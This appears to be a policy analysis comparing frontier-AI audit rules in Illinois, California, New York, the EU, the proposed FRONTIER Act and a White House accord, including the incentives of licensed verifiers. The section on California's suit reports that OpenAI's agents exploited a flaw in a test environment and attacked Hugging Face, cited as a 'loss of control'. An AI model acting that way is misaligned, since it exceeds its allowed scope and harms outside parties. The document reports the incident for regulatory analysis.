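Illinois was the first US state to require audits of frontier developers. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain that California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but neither required a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶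 operations to train a model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so that model alone might not have brought OpenAI under the law.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

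Illinois does much less to set a standard. Each developer must write a safety framework that covers certain topics, such as theft of parameters and risks from internal use, but the developer decides what level of safety is enough. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework and met the law's other duties. If Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge under this law, it would have had to publish the new policy and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would have applied the weaker policy.

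The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for frontier AI. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a Washington panel in December that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

California's two new laws regulate auditors instead of developers. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for recognising independent verification organisations, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a registry that opens by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. Auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft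 would have made them wait 12 months after the audit, which would have done far more to discourage them from softening a report to please a future employer.

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts how to define an adequate audit. The experts were also due to advise by November on whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. Their advice would not be binding until the state acted on it.

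New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to hire an auditor. Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for an evaluator and found none. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can show their compliance in another way.

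In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check those safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no penalties, no qualifications for auditors and no duty to publish their reports. The signatories conceded that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

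| Rules | Do they compel an audit? | Who sets the standard? | What can follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | Mostly the developer | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California's auditor laws | No | The state, but only for auditors | Nothing for the developer |
| New York | No | Mostly the developer | Fines for breaking the law, but no audit to reveal a breach |
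| EU Act and code | Outside evaluation for signatories, with exceptions | EU law in outline, the developer in detail | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or withdrawal of the model |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | The federal government and licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and emergency suspension |
| White House accord | No, but the companies promise one | The companies | Action by the company's own board |

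### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the only American proposal in the table with all three powers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. Under the bill, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check that they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. For very large developers, a licensed verification organisation would also judge whether the framework was good enough. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Anthropic's revenue in its third quarter alone was more than three times the revenue threshold.

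The verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would fail a rule that capped the chance of such a disaster at 0.1%. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, which the developer would have an incentive to overstate.

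The proposed FRONTIER Act would carry stronger consequences than any existing state law. Penalties for breaking its transparency and reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

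As of December 2026, the bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting it after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

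The original bill would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas including third-party audits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the rewrite would override only weaker state laws, so states could still demand more, but Trahan had released only an outline.

Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer before the new Congress began on 3 January 2027. The article's description matches a broader draft that he and Trahan circulated in June more closely than it matches the FRONTIER Act. Any bill that hasn't passed by that date has to start again in the new Congress. At the December panel, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law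 within a year.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, with no audit required. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

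### How licensed verifiers would work

The idea behind the FRONTIER Act's verifiers goes back to work on "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their system would work in five steps:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum acceptable chance that a model helps cause mass deaths.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve this outcome.
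3. It requires each developer to buy oversight from one of them, but lets the developer choose which.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, inspects the developer and penalises violations.
5. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of a private regulator that fails.

The best way to test Heron may change every few months. Officials wouldn't have to know it, because private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

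Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, promotes a milder version. The government would still set outcomes and license verifiers, but participation would be voluntary for developers. Developers that a verifier certified as meeting the standard would gain some protection from lawsuits. Scholl objects that these verifiers couldn't impose a meaningful penalty without cutting off their own income.

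Fathom was also the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version that might have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. Under the law California eventually passed, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. If Heron damaged a hospital's records, the developer could cite the audit it had passed, and the hospital could reply that the auditor had missed the problem.

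That change removed much of developers' reason to take part, but also much of the danger that they would choose lenient verifiers. If Heron's developer expected to pay $300 million in damages over the next few years, and a certificate would halve that, the certificate would be worth $150 million whether or not the audit made Heron safer. The developer would therefore gain most from the verifier that asked for the fewest changes.

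### Would developers choose the most lenient verifier?

Scholl thinks they would, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. He adds that customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because a fire could hurt them, but a company buying an AI model may care more about its features than about a disaster that would mostly harm others. Punishment can also come late or be small. Scholl notes that an accounting firm that audited FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

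Fathom argues that the threat of losing a licence would keep verifiers honest. It praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers improve their methods while the government revokes the licences of those whose work is inadequate. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards that might soon be out of date.

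The threat works only if a lax verifier is likely enough to get caught. Suppose leniency attracts two extra clients, together worth $10 million a year in profit, and losing the licence would cost the verifier $100 million. If people discover leniency only after a disaster, and the yearly chance of that is 1%, the expected penalty is $1 million a year and leniency is profitable. It would remain profitable unless the chance exceeded 10%.

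Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could revoke a verifier's licence without waiting for a disaster if it seriously departed from its approved plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. In the example, re-checking one in five certificates would raise the expected penalty to $20 million if officials always recognised lax work. They would sometimes miss it, because two honest teams can get different results from the same model, but they could at least check whether the verifier did the work it had promised.

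The bill would also let a verifier keep its licence after a certified model failed, if the verifier had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This would reward candour, but it might also encourage verifiers to list every flaw they can think of, making the serious ones harder to spot.

Scholl argues that assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around but would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve testing. A licensing office could preserve competition by assigning the most work to the verifiers whose findings held up best when re-checked. Verifiers would then compete to impress the office instead of the developers. Scholl's objection is convincing against Fathom's version, in which developers choose whether to take part and get legal protection if they pass, but less so against a system in which the state assigns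 verifiers and re-checks their work.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried to require audits of a simpler kind of AI. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools to get a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

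The study couldn't show whether the other 373 employers, over 95% of those studied, had broken the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer that thinks it is exempt doesn't have to say so. Any of the 373 might have used no such tool, or used one in a way the law doesn't cover.

Compliance with the audit rule was 100% if all 373 companies that published no audit were exempt, and 4.6% if none were. If 100 of them should have published one, compliance was 18 out of 118, or about 15%. Wright and his co-authors call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell a company that obeys the law from one that ignores it.

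Illinois will avoid some of this uncertainty. Large frontier developers must register with the state each year, and the state will publish a list of those that do. If a company on the list hasn't published an audit by early 2029, anyone can ask why. But companies often keep their training compute secret, so a developer just above 10²⁶ operations could stay off the list by claiming to be just below.

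Audits required by law can also reveal little. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes.

### One bad result in three places

Suppose Heron is on sale in Illinois and Europe. An auditor finds that the company cut Heron's biology test from five days to two before release. A full test later showed that Heron exceeded the danger threshold in the company's framework, so the company should have added stronger filters before selling it.

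**Under Illinois law**, an auditor who finds a material deviation describes it, recommends improvements and gives the signed report to the developer, not to the state. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If either office asks to see the report, the developer can still redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can.

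The Attorney General can then sue the company for not following its own framework, but doesn't have to, and nobody else can sue under the Act. The penalty for a first violation would be up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in its third quarter. The state can't use the finding to order the company to withdraw Heron.

Delay weakens the law further. If the developer shortened the test in February and the yearly audit ended in December, the public might not find out until January, when the developer might already have replaced Heron.

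**Under EU law**, the developer must reduce the risk whether or not anyone outside the company knows about it. If it signed the code, it must also keep the EU's AI Office informed about its risk assessment and safeguards. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it. It can then ask the company to add safeguards, restrict Heron or withdraw it, and fine the company if it refuses, but it can also decide to do nothing. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter pace.

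Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to an independent committee of the company's board, which should make sure that staff fix the problem. The signatories haven't agreed on what should happen next if the directors decide that the existing filters are good enough. The public may never learn of the bad result.

In all three cases, only the developer has to act on the finding. Only the EU lets an outside body take Heron off the market because of the finding. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power, but only if the danger were catastrophic and imminent.

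### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 without waiting for an audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

A state can therefore try to punish a developer even if it has no power to compel an audit. If California wins, a court could fine OpenAI and order it to change how it tests models, which goes further than anything in the Illinois audit law. But California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who had examined the test environment in June might have found the flaw before OpenAI's agents did.

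Lawsuits and audits can support each other. A company that expects lawsuits has more reason to fix what its auditor finds. If the company ignores a written warning, a state will find it easier to prove that the company's managers knew about the danger. But the prospect of being sued may also tempt managers to choose an auditor who puts less in writing.

### Do audit duties protect the largest firms?

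A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and 0.01% for one that brings in $50 billion. If three states each required a separate audit, the smaller developer would pay 3%. Schruers told the December panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses and might lead some to withdraw from certain states.

Lawmakers have tried to limit these costs. Illinois exempts companies with $500 million or less in revenue, and counts affiliates' revenue so that a large firm can't qualify by splitting itself up. The state's emergency management agency must also identify federal rules that are at least as strict, including on audits, so that a developer can comply with those instead.

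Revenue can be a poor guide to what a developer can afford. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit would cover companies with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, but only if they had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over that period would average $20 million in revenue and $400 million in spending a year. A $5 million audit would equal a quarter of its annual revenue but add only 1.25% to its annual spending, so the cost wouldn't decide whether the company could compete.

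Finding an auditor could be a bigger problem. A developer that becomes large enough for the Illinois law to apply has as little as 90 days to hire one. If only a few groups can do the work and the biggest developers have already booked them, the newcomer might have to hire someone less competent or break the law.

The thresholds also leave out some developers of dangerous models. The imagined laboratory with forty staff and a model that finds flaws in hospital software would be exempt from every American audit requirement described here. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If dangerous models became cheaper to train, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

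Company support for these laws is another reason for suspicion, since a large firm may welcome rules that burden its rivals. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. But NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits in the June draft could endanger trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

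OpenAI's support has at least two innocent explanations. A developer that already pays for outside assessments loses little if its rivals must do the same, and each company in a race can be more cautious if the others have to be cautious too. But OpenAI might also want a single federal rule to replace stricter state laws. Trahan's rewrite helps test for that motive, because it keeps the audits but would no longer protect companies from stricter state laws. A company that wanted the audits for their own sake should still support them.

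On the evidence so far, the cost of an audit is unlikely to entrench the leading firms, which already benefit from far larger barriers, such as the price of compute. The legitimacy they gain from passing may protect them more than the cost does. If hospitals bought AI only from developers with a clean audit report, a small developer legally exempt from audits would have no report to show. It would have to pay $5 million for an audit or lose those customers, even though the exemption was meant to help it compete.

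The largest firms could also use a clean audit report in politics. An executive questioned about the company's power over chips or customers could answer that independent auditors had approved its practices, even though they had looked only at its safety framework. California's agency must state prominently that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. Illinois could require a similar notice on the first page of every audit report, saying that the auditor did not examine whether the company has too much power. The state could also use some of the fees it collects from large developers to pay for audits of smaller developers that request them, though legislators would first have to permit this.
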